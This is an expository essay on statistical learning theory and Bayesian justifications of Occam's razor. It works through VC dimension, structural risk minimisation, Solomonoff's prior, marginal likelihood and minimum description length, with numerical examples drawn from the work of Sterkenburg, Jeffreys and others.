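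Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compare the VC dimension with Popper's very similar-looking measure and find that the two differ. For Popper, a theory has a dimension of at least d only if it can accommodate every possible set of d observations, whereas a class has a VC dimension of at least d if it can shatter just one set of d cases. No straight line can label three points in a row "yes", "no", "yes", so Popper's definition would give straight lines a dimension of 2.

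The VC dimension limits how many labellings a class can produce. Once m is larger than the VC dimension d, the number of labellings of m cases is at most (2.72 m/d)^d. This bound grows as a power of m, while the number of possible labellings, 2^m, grows exponentially. Straight lines can produce at most 999,002 labellings of 1,000 points, out of about 10^301. If coin tosses decided the labels, the chance that some line fits them all would be less than one in 10^295.

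This lets us repeat the counting argument for an infinite class. Suppose a line has a true error above ε but makes no mistakes on a sample of m points. On an imaginary second sample of the same size, it would make at least εm/2 mistakes at least half the time. Because the draws are independent, drawing all 2m points first and splitting them at random into two samples gives the same probabilities. For any one labelling with that many mistakes, the chance that all the mistakes fall in the second sample is at most 2^(−εm/2). Lines that give the same labels to all 2m points count as one, so the proof adds up one such chance for each labelling. With 1,000 observations, there are 2,000 points in total, which lines can label in about 4 million ways. If we allow a 5% probability of failure, the bound on the true error of any line that fits the sample is about 5.5%.

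### Why counting parameters is not enough

For polynomials, VC dimension rises with the number of parameters, but this isn't true of every family of hypotheses. Suppose the hypothesis with parameter α labels a number x "yes" when sin(αx) is positive and "no" otherwise. This family has one parameter, but its VC dimension is infinite.

For the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, α can be π times a whole number that encodes the labels. The number's last digit is 1. Moving left from there, the next digits are 1 for each case labelled "no" and 0 for each case labelled "yes", in order. For the labels "no", "yes", "no", the number is 1011. At x = 0.1, αx is 101.1π, and the sine is negative. At x = 0.01 it is 10.11π, and the sine is positive. At x = 0.001 it is 1.011π, and the sine is negative. The same method works for any labels and any number of cases, because the number's digits are in effect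 a lookup table.

Vapnik concluded that Occam's razor is misleading and that statistical theory should perhaps discard it, because the mathematics doesn't support its preference for the explanation with the fewest free parameters. Sterkenburg's 2025 paper, subtitled *The Core Argument* and a precursor to the 2026 one, instead argues that a class that can fit so many patterns is complex in an ordinary sense of the word, which the VC dimension makes precise. Describing the same class differently can change the number of parameters but not the VC dimension. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni are more cautious and prefer to call the VC dimension an alternative to simplicity.

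Sterkenburg's defence of the word seems reasonable, but it changes what Occam's razor is about. The VC dimension measures only classes, so a class can have a low capacity even if it consists of a handful of very complicated polynomials.

### When the sample error reveals the true error

Labels are often noisy, and sometimes no hypothesis in a class fits the sample perfectly. The *sample error* of a hypothesis is the share of observed cases it mislabels. By the law of large numbers, the sample error of any one hypothesis chosen in advance approaches its true error as the sample grows. But as in the counting argument, the learner needs a guarantee that covers every hypothesis at once.

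A class has a *uniform guarantee* if, for any tolerance ε and probability of failure δ, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample error and the true error of every hypothesis in the class differ by at most ε. The required sample size must be the same for every possible source. The central theorem of the field is that a class has a uniform guarantee exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The gap between sample error and true error is then at most a constant times

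sqrt((VC dimension − log δ) / m).

The logarithm of δ is negative, so subtracting it makes the gap larger. Because of the square root, halving the gap takes four times as many observations.

An infinite VC dimension rules out a uniform guarantee because, for any sample size m, the class shatters some set of 100m cases. If the source draws evenly from that set, the sample contains at most 1% of the cases, and the class includes a hypothesis that labels every sampled case correctly and every other case wrongly. That hypothesis has zero sample error but a true error of at least 99%.

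On a finite domain every class has a finite VC dimension, so the theorem gives a guarantee even for the class of all hypotheses on 20-bit strings. But that class has a VC dimension of 1,048,576, and the guarantee is not useful until the sample is larger than the domain. In practice, the guarantee's usefulness depends on how large the VC dimension is compared with the sample.

### Keeping the class simple

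A learner with a uniform guarantee can choose the hypothesis with the lowest sample error. The sample error of that hypothesis then indicates its true error, a benefit Sterkenburg calls "what you see is what you get". The chosen hypothesis is also nearly the best in the class. Suppose the guarantee is that sample error and true error differ by at most g for every hypothesis in the class. The best hypothesis, meaning the one with the lowest true error, then has a sample error at most g above its true error, and the chosen hypothesis has a sample error no higher than that. The true error of the chosen hypothesis is at most g above its own sample error, so it is at most 2g above the lowest true error in the class. If g is 3 percentage points and the best hypothesis has a true error of 10%, the chosen hypothesis has a true error of at most 16%.

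Sterkenburg turns this into what he calls a *means-ends* argument for simplicity. Learners should want these two benefits and can have them only if the hypothesis class is simple, so they should keep it simple. Because a lower VC dimension gives a smaller gap, the argument also supports preferring simpler classes by degree, for instance straight lines over quadratic curves as boundaries between "yes" and "no". The designers of an early neural network for reading handwritten digits used this reasoning in 1989 when they kept the number of free parameters low to reduce the VC dimension.

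Neither benefit depends on the class containing a good hypothesis. Suppose the correct label of a 20-bit string is "yes" when an odd number of its bits are on. No conjunction predicts this label appreciably better than a coin toss, so a learner restricted to conjunctions will find a nearly best one with a true error of about 50%. The learner will at least find out that something is wrong. For conjunctions and 1,000 observations, a version of the guarantee for finite classes gives a gap of about 11 percentage points between true error and sample error, so with 95% probability even the conjunction that looks best will mislabel about 39% of the sample or more.

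The true error of the chosen hypothesis is therefore the sum of two parts. The *approximation error* is the true error of the best hypothesis in the class, and the *estimation error* is how much worse the chosen hypothesis is than the best one. Simplifying the class reduces the bound on the estimation error but removes hypotheses, which may raise the approximation error. Someone who simplified as far as possible would choose a class with a single hypothesis, which has a VC dimension of 0 and leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg accepts this and says that knowledge of the problem has to determine how far to simplify.

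The probability 1 − δ refers to the drawing of the sample, so a learner needs a further step to get from a low sample error to a belief that this particular hypothesis has a low true error. Sterkenburg mentions an argument in the style of the statistician Ronald Fisher that either the two errors are close or something exceptional has happened, and that it is reasonable to rule out the exceptional.

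### Trading fit for simplicity

A learner often doesn't know enough to choose a simple class beforehand. A boundary might need a polynomial of degree 2 or degree 12. The class of all polynomials covers both, but its VC dimension is infinite, so it has no uniform guarantee.

*Structural risk minimisation*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, deals with this by dividing the large class into a sequence of smaller ones, each with a finite VC dimension. Before seeing the sample, the learner gives each smaller class a weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Each class then gets its share of the probability of failure, as each hypothesis did in Langford's bound. The learner chooses the hypothesis with the lowest sum of its sample error and a penalty of order

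sqrt((VC dimension − log weight − log δ) / m).

The VC dimension and the weight are those of the class that contains the hypothesis. If several classes contain it, the smallest penalty counts.

Suppose each case is a single number and each hypothesis answers "yes" where some polynomial is not negative. With polynomials of degree n or less, the VC dimension is n + 1. Let the weight be 2^(−n), m be 1,000, δ be 0.05, and the unknown constant in front of the square root be 1. The sample errors in this table are invented for illustration.

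| Highest degree | VC dimension | Lowest sample error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 8% | 9.5% | 17.5% |
| 9 | 10 | 5% | 13.9% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 21 | 2% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The method chooses a polynomial of degree 3, although others fit the sample better. With more observations, all the penalties shrink and the method may choose a higher degree. But with these 1,000 observations, it can never choose a degree above 193, whatever their labels. One of the two constant answers always gets at least half of the sample right, so the first class's sum of error and penalty is never above 57.5%, and from degree 194 onwards the penalty alone is larger than that.

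Machine-learning researchers call adding such a penalty *regularisation*. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper defends it with a second means-ends argument. When the class is too complex for the first argument, a learner can still have weaker forms of the two benefits, but only by trading fit for simplicity. The sample error of the chosen hypothesis still indicates its true error, to within the penalty for its class. The chosen hypothesis is also nearly the best in the large class, but the margin is now twice the penalty for the smaller class that contains the best hypothesis. The learner can't calculate this margin beforehand because it doesn't know which class that is.

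In support of the "only", Sterkenburg proves that choosing the lowest sample error without a penalty cannot give even a weaker guarantee of this kind when the VC dimension is infinite. The proof starts with any hypothesis in the class and a set of 2m cases that the class shatters. A source draws evenly from these cases, giving each one the hypothesis's label with probability 2/3 and the opposite label with probability 1/3. Many of the cases in a sample of m will appear only once, and some of those will have the wrong label. Since the class can fit any labelling of these cases, minimising the sample error means copying the wrong labels. For every large enough m, the result has a true error at least 1/48 above that of the original hypothesis, with probability greater than 1/45. A larger sample does not help, because there is a source of this kind for each sample size.

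The theorem rules out one method, but it does not show that every successful method must penalise complexity. Sterkenburg admits this and mentions a possible exception, cross-validation, which tests hypotheses on data held back from the fitting.

The weaker benefits depend on how well the chosen sequence of classes suits the problem, but Sterkenburg argues that they are still worth having because the learner has much to gain and little to lose. For example, a learner might have 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, all with equal weights, and a sample of 10,000. Treating the largest class as one undivided class gives a gap of about 10.1%, again with the constant set to 1. Under structural risk minimisation, the penalty is only 5.7% for the 25th class but rises to 10.4% for the largest. The guarantee is therefore much stronger if a good hypothesis lies in one of the earlier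 classes, and only slightly weaker otherwise.

If the sequence of classes suits the problem badly, the learner will probably notice, because the chosen hypothesis will either come from an early class and have a high sample error or come from a late class and have a large penalty. Either result is a sign that the learner should try another sequence.

The flexibility argument gives a good reason to regularise when one can start again, but less reassurance when one must act on the first result. It does not assume that simple hypotheses are probably true, though critics reply that its guarantees are most useful when the world happens to match the chosen ordering of hypotheses. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to current practice, because some neural networks predict well with enormous capacity and no explicit penalty for complexity.

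### Classes tailored to the data

Forster and Sober raised a difficulty for their own approach, now known as the subfamily problem. It seems that any overfitted curve can count as simple if it is put in a class of its own. For example, the polynomial of degree 4 that passes through the five measurements can be the only member of a class. This class has no adjustable parameters, because the polynomial's coefficients are fixed. The maximum log-likelihood is 0 and there is nothing to subtract, so Akaike's estimate is 0, higher than the −3.4 for straight lines. Structural risk minimisation has the same problem. A class with one member has a VC dimension of 0, so the method would have chosen the polynomial if this class had been in the sequence with a reasonable weight.

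But the estimate of 0 is wrong. On new measurements at the same five inputs, the polynomial's expected log-likelihood would be about −4.0, because it still follows the old errors, while the fitted straight line's would be about −2.6.

The mistake is choosing the class after seeing the data. Akaike's estimate is correct on average over the samples that the source might produce, provided the class stays the same from one sample to the next. Someone who builds a class around the polynomial that fits would have built a different class if the errors had been different. This learner is therefore choosing from all polynomials of degree 4, which have five parameters, so the right estimate is the −5.0 in the table. Similarly, a learner who would build a class around any labelling is using the class of all lookup tables and has no uniform guarantee.

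Sterkenburg answers that guarantees of this kind depend on choices made before seeing the sample. He grants that this can be counter-intuitive. Two people may end up with the same polynomial and the same five measurements, but only the one who wrote the polynomial down beforehand may take its perfect fit at face value.

Structural risk minimisation gives no general reason to prefer a straight line to a quadratic curve that fits equally well. That preference has to come from whoever arranges the classes of polynomials. The method comes with guarantees if the classes are ordered by degree, which seems natural, but also if a learner puts some complicated polynomials in the first class and the straight lines in the hundredth.

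## The Bayesian argument for simple hypotheses

In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief, and observations change it by a fixed rule. Bayesians have two reasons for preferring a straight line to a quadratic curve that fits equally well. One is that simple hypotheses should have a higher *prior*, the probability a hypothesis has before anyone sees the observations. The other is that the rule itself favours a simple class of hypotheses over a flexible one, even if both have the same prior, because the flexible class spreads its predictions over more possible outcomes.

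The fixed rule is Bayes's theorem. For two hypotheses A and B it can take the form

posterior odds of A over B = prior odds × (probability of the observations if A is true / probability if B is true).

The posterior odds are the odds after the observations. Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the *Bayes factor*. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) credits this form of the theorem to a 1921 paper by the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys.

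In the 20-bit example, the true rule and the lookup table both give the observed labels a probability of 1. The Bayes factor is 1, so the sample doesn't change the odds between them. If the rule is more probable than the table after the sample, it must have been more probable before it.

### Why Wrinch and Jeffreys favoured simple laws

Wrinch and Jeffreys were responding to a problem that the philosopher C. D. Broad had raised in 1918. Suppose a population has n members, and the number with some property is equally likely beforehand to be anything from 0 to n. If someone examines m members and all of them have the property, the probability that the whole population has it is only (m + 1)/(n + 1). When m is a thousand and n is a million, this is 0.1%. The probability that the next member examined has the property is (m + 1)/(m + 2), or 99.9%, so the problem arises only for the general law.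 Jeffreys called the result preposterous, because it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples.

Their solution was to give the law itself a prior k that does not shrink as the population grows. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a formula in 1932 that shows the effect. If the rest of the prior probability is spread evenly over the other possible proportions in a very large population, m favourable cases without an exception raise the law's probability to

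(m + 1)k / (mk + 1).

A law with a prior of 1% reaches 91% after a thousand favourable cases.

Infinitely many laws may compete, however, and they cannot all have the same positive prior, because the total would exceed 1. Jeffreys pointed out that they can all have positive priors if these form a series that adds up to 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. He gave the simplest laws the highest priors, arguing that physicists already favour simple laws. A physicist who takes seven measurements of a ball rolling down a slope will trust a simple square law that misses some of them by a centimetre or two over a seven-term polynomial that fits them all exactly.

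The mathematics supports only part of this. Fewer than 1,000 laws can have a prior above 0.1%, so if there are only finitely many laws at each level of complexity, all sufficiently complicated laws must have priors no higher than that. But the largest prior could still go to a law of moderate complexity, and for any two particular laws, the more complicated one could have the higher prior. Jeffreys's ordering comes from the habits of physicists, and a justification of Occam's razor ought to explain why those habits are good ones. The astronomer William Jefferys (not to be confused with Harold Jeffreys) and the statistician James Berger make a similar complaint in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (1992), where they write that the appeal to prior probabilities seems to beg the question.

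Jeffreys also needed a measure of simplicity. He considered laws written as differential equations with whole-number coefficients, and defined an equation's complexity as the sum of its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. This gives a very low prior to laws with finely adjusted constants. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb had tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation very slightly from 2. Writing such an exponent in whole numbers takes coefficients in the millions, so Jeffreys thought the proposal was not worth considering.

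According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys suggested a prior probability of 2^(−m) or 6/(π²m²) for complexity m. Both series add up to 1, but the first favours simplicity much more strongly. It makes complexity 10 about a thousand times as probable as complexity 20, while the second makes it only four times as probable. Jeffreys doubted that anyone had defined m satisfactorily.

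A further objection is that a simpler law can be a special case of a more complicated one. Every straight line is also a quadratic curve whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so "the relation is a straight line" can't be more probable than "the relation is a quadratic curve". *Laws of Physics* (2023) answers that simplicity is a guide to which proposition is a law of nature, not to truth in general. Both propositions may be true when only the simpler one is a law. Jeffreys's later statistical tests avoid the problem by comparing hypotheses that exclude each other, such as "the coefficient is zero" and "the coefficient is not zero".

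### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a prior that applies to anything one can write as a string of bits. It measures simplicity by the length of computer programs instead of the form of equations.

Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits by tossing a fair coin. A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 2^(−10), and one of 20 bits with probability 2^(−20). Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

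Q(x) = the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that output x.

The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which it has produced x. If three programs produced x, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits, Q(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or 3/16.

The sum cannot exceed 1, by the same Kraft inequality that limits the number of short codewords. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this by matching each program with an interval. The program 0110, for instance, corresponds to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins 0.0110, an interval of length 1/16. No program in the sum is the beginning of another, so the intervals do not overlap and their total length is at most 1.

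We can predict the next bit by comparing Q for the two possible continuations. If the shortest program that continues with a 1 is ten bits shorter than the shortest that continues with a 0, and longer programs add little to Q, the odds in favour of a 1 are about 1,000 to 1.

The same weights can serve as a prior for the hypotheses in the 20-bit example. The conjunction gets 2^(−32) and the full lookup table 2^(−21,000). Both fit the sample perfectly, so the sample does not change the odds between them, and the conjunction remains 2^20,968, or about 10^6,312, times as probable as the table.

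A harder case is a rule that follows the conjunction except on one string outside the sample. It takes 20 or so extra bits to describe, so it has about a millionth of the conjunction's weight. But there are about a million such rules, and together they weigh about as much as the conjunction. The probability that the conjunction is exactly right is therefore at most about one half. This barely affects predictions, because each of these rules is wrong about a different string. For any one new string, the hypotheses that give the wrong label carry only about a millionth of the total weight.

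### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his method predicts well whenever the source is computable, meaning that a computer could calculate the probability of each outcome. Unlike the counting argument, this result does not require independent draws, so each outcome may depend on all the earlier ones.

The bound uses the *logarithmic loss*. A predictor that gave probability p to the outcome that occurred loses log2(1/p) bits. The loss is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and about 6.6 bits if p was 1%. Since the probabilities of successive outcomes multiply, their losses add up, and the total loss on a sequence x is log2(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

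One can write Solomonoff's prior as a weighted average of all the sources that a computer can handle, in a sense explained below. Let w be the weight of the true source, and let S(x) be the probability it gives to x. No other term in the average is negative, so

Q(x) ≥ w × S(x).

Taking logarithms gives

total loss of Q ≤ total loss of the true source + log2(1/w).

The last term does not depend on the length of the sequence, so even over an infinite run of predictions, Solomonoff's method loses at most log2(1/w) bits more than someone who knew the true source. The average excess per prediction therefore shrinks towards zero.

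If the source is deterministic and has a weight of 2^(−32), the method loses at most 32 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 32 times. If the source instead has a weight of 2^(−21,000), the bound rises to 21,000 times, which is no help to someone with a thousand observations.

Nobody can run the method, because calculating Q(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually output x, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. One can estimate Q(x) by running more and more programs for longer and adding the weights of those that have output x so far. These estimates never decrease and approach the right value, but nobody can tell how close they are.

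### Why the bound does not justify the razor

Solomonoff's method favours short programs, and it converges on the truth for every computable source. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs and rejects the argument, found in the literature, that these two properties show that favouring short programs leads to the truth.

The proof of the bound requires only that the true source have a positive weight, so it works for any other weighting that meets this condition. Suppose we swap the weights in the 20-bit example, so that the table gets 2^(−32) and the conjunction gets 2^(−21,000). If the conjunction is true, the bound on the total loss rises from 32 bits to 21,000 bits. This bound is much weaker but still finite, so the predictions still converge.

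The point holds in general. Each universal computer gives a different version of Solomonoff's predictor, and Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved that these versions are exactly the Bayesian averages over all sources whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, provided that every source has a positive weight and a computer can approximate the weights in the same way. Sterkenburg concludes that the supposed preference for simplicity is the assumption that the source is computable. The argument then shows only that predictors based on this assumption are reliable if it is true.

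Convergence is not all that matters, since with limited data a loss of 32 bits is far better than one of 21,000. But if the correct source is the table rather than the conjunction, the exchanged weights give the better guarantee. The bound is better when the correct source has a high weight, but it gives no reason to think that this source is simple.

Another possible defence assumes nothing about the source. The inequality above holds for every sequence, even if S is a rival prediction method included in the average, so Solomonoff's method loses at most a fixed number of bits more than the rival. If every usable prediction method is computable, this would make Solomonoff's method nearly as good as any method anyone could use. Sterkenburg considered this interpretation more promising in the 2016 paper. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that it fails too, using a construction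 that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by calculating its probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step and it never learns the sequence.

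Solomonoff's predictor escapes this argument only because it is uncomputable, so it is not usable either. Allowing methods that a computer can approximate from below does not help. The prior Q can be approximated this way, but a prediction is a ratio of two values of Q, and improving the estimate of the denominator may lower the ratio. Estimates of the prediction can therefore get worse before they get better, so anyone who uses them needs a rule for when to stop calculating. If that rule is computable, so is the resulting predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it fails.

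Solomonoff regarded the method as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation if one chooses a suitable universal computer. The advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to little more than advice to consider many hypotheses. The choice of computer matters because the invariance theorem limits its effect only to a constant factor, which can be arbitrarily large.

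### How averaging penalises flexibility

The automatic penalty on flexibility arises from comparing whole classes of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible observations. It does not require giving simple hypotheses a higher prior.

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and writes down the sequence of heads and tails. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The alternative is a class of hypotheses, one for each possible bias θ, where θ is the probability of heads. If we know nothing about the bias, we can treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The class's *marginal likelihood* is the average probability that its members give to the observations, with each member weighted by its prior within the class:

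marginal likelihood = ∫ P(observations | θ) p(θ) dθ.

For a particular sequence with x heads and y tails, P(observations | θ) is θ^x (1 − θ)^y, and its average over a uniform prior is x! y! / (x + y + 1)!. For five heads in ten tosses, this average is 5! 5!/11!, or 1/2,772. The fair coin gives every sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024, so the result favours the fair coin by a factor of 2.7. For nine heads, the average is 9! 1!/11!, or 1/110, so the result favours the unknown bias by a factor of 9.3.

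| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Best-fitting bias | Unknown bias, averaged | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | 2.7 for the fair coin |
| 6 | 1/1,024 | 1/837 | 1/2,310 | 2.3 for the fair coin |
| 7 | 1/1,024 | 1/450 | 1/1,320 | 1.3 for the fair coin |
| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/149 | 1/495 | 2.1 for the unknown bias |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/26 | 1/110 | 9.3 for the unknown bias |
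| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1/11 | 93 for the unknown bias |

The best-fitting bias never does worse than the fair coin, so judging each class by its best member would never favour the fair coin. The average over θ does worse than the best-fitting bias because it includes the values of θ that fit badly.

Under the unknown-bias hypothesis, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally likely before the tosses, with a probability of 1/11. That probability is divided equally among the 252 sequences with five heads, so each has a probability of 1/2,772. Only ten sequences have nine heads, so each of those has a probability of 1/110. A fair coin makes results near the middle of the range more likely. Its probability of five heads is about 25%, compared with 9% under the unknown bias, but its probability of nine heads is less than 1%.

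The physicist David MacKay made this explanation well known in machine learning in the early 1990s. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) describes how MacKay drew the possible data along a line and plotted the probability that each class gives them. A simple class has a tall, narrow curve and a complicated one has a low, wide curve. Both curves enclose the same area, so if the observed data fall where the narrow curve is high, the simple class has the higher marginal likelihood.

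Jefferys and Berger also call a hypothesis simple when it makes sharp predictions. In their example, a friend known for practical jokes may be using a coin with two heads. That hypothesis allows only one sequence of ten tosses, so the fair coin is the more flexible hypothesis. Each head doubles the odds on the two-headed coin. If those odds started at 1 to 1,000, ten heads in a row would bring them to about even.

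A hypothesis can make sharp predictions without having a short description, though. Suppose that after ten tosses someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did. Whatever the sequence was, this hypothesis gives it a probability of 1, which is 1,024 times its probability under a fair coin. The lookup table likewise gives the observed labels a probability of 1. Marginal likelihood alone can't rule out such hypotheses.

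Hypotheses of the form "the coin was bound to produce this sequence" lose their advantage when we treat them as members of a class. There are 1,024 of them, and if they share the prior equally, the average probability they give to any sequence is 1/1,024, the same as the fair coin gives it. In the 20-bit example, if every possible labelling has the same prior, the class of all hypotheses gives the thousand labels a marginal likelihood of 2^(−1,000). The conjunctions give them at least one in 3.5 billion, because one conjunction in that many is the true rule. The Bayes factor in favour of the conjunctions is more than 10^291. The penalty on the table that memorises the labels comes from dividing the prior among a vast number of alternatives, and does not depend on their lengths.

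### Mercury's orbit

Jefferys and Berger apply the same reasoning to the anomaly that Newcomb tried to explain. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves slightly on each revolution. After allowing for the pull of the other planets, astronomers in the 1920s measured a remaining movement of 41.6 arcseconds per century. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts 42.9, with nothing to adjust. Newton's theory can account for the movement only with an addition such as an unseen planet, a ring of matter around the Sun or a changed exponent, each with a quantity that one can adjust to give almost any answer.

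They represent the adjustable Newtonian theory by a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 50 arcseconds. This distribution gives some probability to values near 41.6, but also to values near −30 and 80. With a measurement error of 2 arcseconds, Einstein's theory is favoured by 28.6 to 1, even though the best-adjusted version of Newton's fits the measurement better.

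The standard deviation of 50 is a judgement, but any normal distribution centred on zero gives a ratio of at least about 27.8 to 1. The ratio is lowest when the standard deviation is close to the measured value of 41.6. A standard deviation of 500 would raise it to about 200 to 1, and one of 10 would raise it to many thousands, because a movement of 41.6 would then be very unlikely. Someone could get a lower ratio by centring the distribution on 41.6, but only after looking at the measurement.

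### Minimum description length

Choosing the hypothesis that allows the shortest total description of the observations combines the two Bayesian arguments. It relies on a correspondence between probabilities and code lengths, which Bédard illustrates with a race between eight horses. Four of them have chances of winning of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four have a chance of 1/64 each. A fixed-length code needs three bits to report the winner. A code that uses log2(1/p) bits for a horse with probability p needs one bit for the favourite and six for each outsider, but only two bits on average. No code that a receiver can decode without separators has a lower average.

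Bayes's theorem makes the posterior probability of a hypothesis proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to the observations. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the product into a sum. The most probable hypothesis is therefore the one with the smallest value of

log2(1/prior) + log2(1/probability of the observations given the hypothesis).

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to state the observations to someone who already knows the hypothesis. The principle of *minimum description length*, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) explains that the method in effect replaces an unknown prior with one that depends on the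 code used to write hypotheses.

In the 20-bit example, suppose the sender and the receiver both have the thousand strings, and the receiver lacks only the labels. Writing out the labels takes 1,000 bits. A hypothesis that makes mistakes needs a supplement identifying the labels it gets wrong. The table leaves out the roughly ten bits needed to state how many mistakes there are.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the labels, given the hypothesis | Total |
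|---|---|---|---|
| True conjunction | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| "No" for every string | a few | 806 | about 810 |
| Lookup table, labels only | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Lookup table, strings and labels | 21,000 | 0 | 21,000 |

As before, the conjunction compresses the labels and the lookup table does not. The rule that always outputs "no" now has a score too, and it scores better than the lookup table even though it mislabels a quarter of the sample.

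The method also works when no short hypothesis fits perfectly. If recording errors had made 20 labels wrong, it would take 138 bits to say which 20 of the thousand they were. The conjunction and its list of exceptions would take 170 bits in total, still far below 1,000. A longer rule that accounted for some of the errors would be worthwhile only if it shortened the list by more bits than it added to the hypothesis.

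The coin results also translate into code lengths. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, every sequence takes 10 bits. Under the unknown-bias hypothesis, a sequence with five heads takes 11.4 bits, but one with nine heads takes only 6.8.

The sender and the receiver must agree on the code before seeing the sample, as with Langford's bound. A large saving is then good evidence that the hypothesis describes a regularity, because very few sets of labels have short descriptions, as in the counting argument.

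### The prior within each class

Marginal likelihood is an average over the members of the class, so it depends on their weights. In the coin example, under a uniform prior, a coin that almost always lands heads is as likely as one that is nearly fair. Someone who knew that coins are rarely very uneven might instead spread the prior over biases between 0.4 and 0.6. The marginal likelihood of five heads in ten would then be about 1/1,094, and the factor in favour of the fair coin would drop from 2.7 to 1.07. With nine heads, the marginal likelihood would be about 1/746, and the factor in favour of the unknown bias would drop from 9.3 to 1.4. The same tosses therefore provide almost no evidence either way under the narrower prior.

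Fowlie finds the same dependence on the prior in Jeffreys's example of a falling object. One law makes the object's height quadratic in time, and the other adds a cubic term with an unknown coefficient. If the prior for that coefficient is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 metres per second cubed, four measurements favour the quadratic law by about 120 to 1. If the standard deviation is far below 1 metre per second cubed, the Bayes factor is close to 1, so the extra parameter is barely penalised.

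The right width for the prior depends on what the cubic term stands for. Fowlie suggests a very narrow prior if the term represents a possible change in the strength of gravity, and a wide one if it represents the fluttering of a falling sheet of paper. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who described the automatic penalty in 1979, had already warned that it depends crucially on prior information and that one can invent cases in which Bayes's theorem contradicts Occam's razor. Jefferys and Berger likewise call this version of the razor "not fully automatic".

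Sometimes the prior within a class comes from established knowledge. Haldane wanted to know whether two genes in a species of primrose lay on the same chromosome. If they lie on different chromosomes, exactly half the offspring should show a new combination of traits, so this hypothesis has no adjustable quantity. If they lie on the same one, the proportion can be anything up to a half. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two genes picked at random have a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, of lying on different ones. For genes on the same chromosome, Haldane treated all proportions up to a half as about equally likely. In a family of 400 plants, 160 of which showed a new combination, the probability of different chromosomes fell from 92% to 2.8%.

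Most scientific hypotheses have no equivalent of a chromosome count to settle the prior. The penalty on a flexible class is then only as well founded as the judgement about which of its members are plausible. This hardly matters when the answer barely changes across all reasonable priors, as with Mercury. But it is misleading to call the penalty automatic when the answer changes as much as it does in the falling-object example.

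### Marginal likelihood and prediction

Even with a reasonable prior, the class with the highest marginal likelihood need not be the best one for predicting what comes next. The reason is that marginal likelihood includes predictions made before the class had learned anything from the data. As in Fowlie's calculation, one can write it as a product:

P(first observation) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

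Fowlie's factor of 120 is the product of factors of about 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2 for the four measurements. Most of it comes from the third measurement, because the first two roughly determine the quadratic law's two parameters, so it makes a sharp prediction for the third, while the cubic law still has a free parameter. By the fourth measurement, both laws make fairly specific predictions and the difference between them is small.

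Suppose two people use the cubic law, one with a prior standard deviation of 50 for the coefficient and the other with 5,000. Once they have enough measurements to determine the coefficient closely, they will make nearly the same predictions. But if the coefficient turns out to be small, the second version's marginal likelihood will be about a hundred times lower, however many more measurements they add. The difference comes from the second person's vaguer prior and has almost no bearing on future predictions.

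The ranking can even favour the hypothesis that predicts worse. Suppose a coin with a true bias of 58% lands heads 58 times in a hundred tosses. The Bayes factor favours a fair coin over a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior on that bias, by about 2.3 to 1. But the fair-coin hypothesis gives heads a probability of 50% on the next toss, while the unknown-bias hypothesis, updated on the hundred tosses, gives 57.8%.

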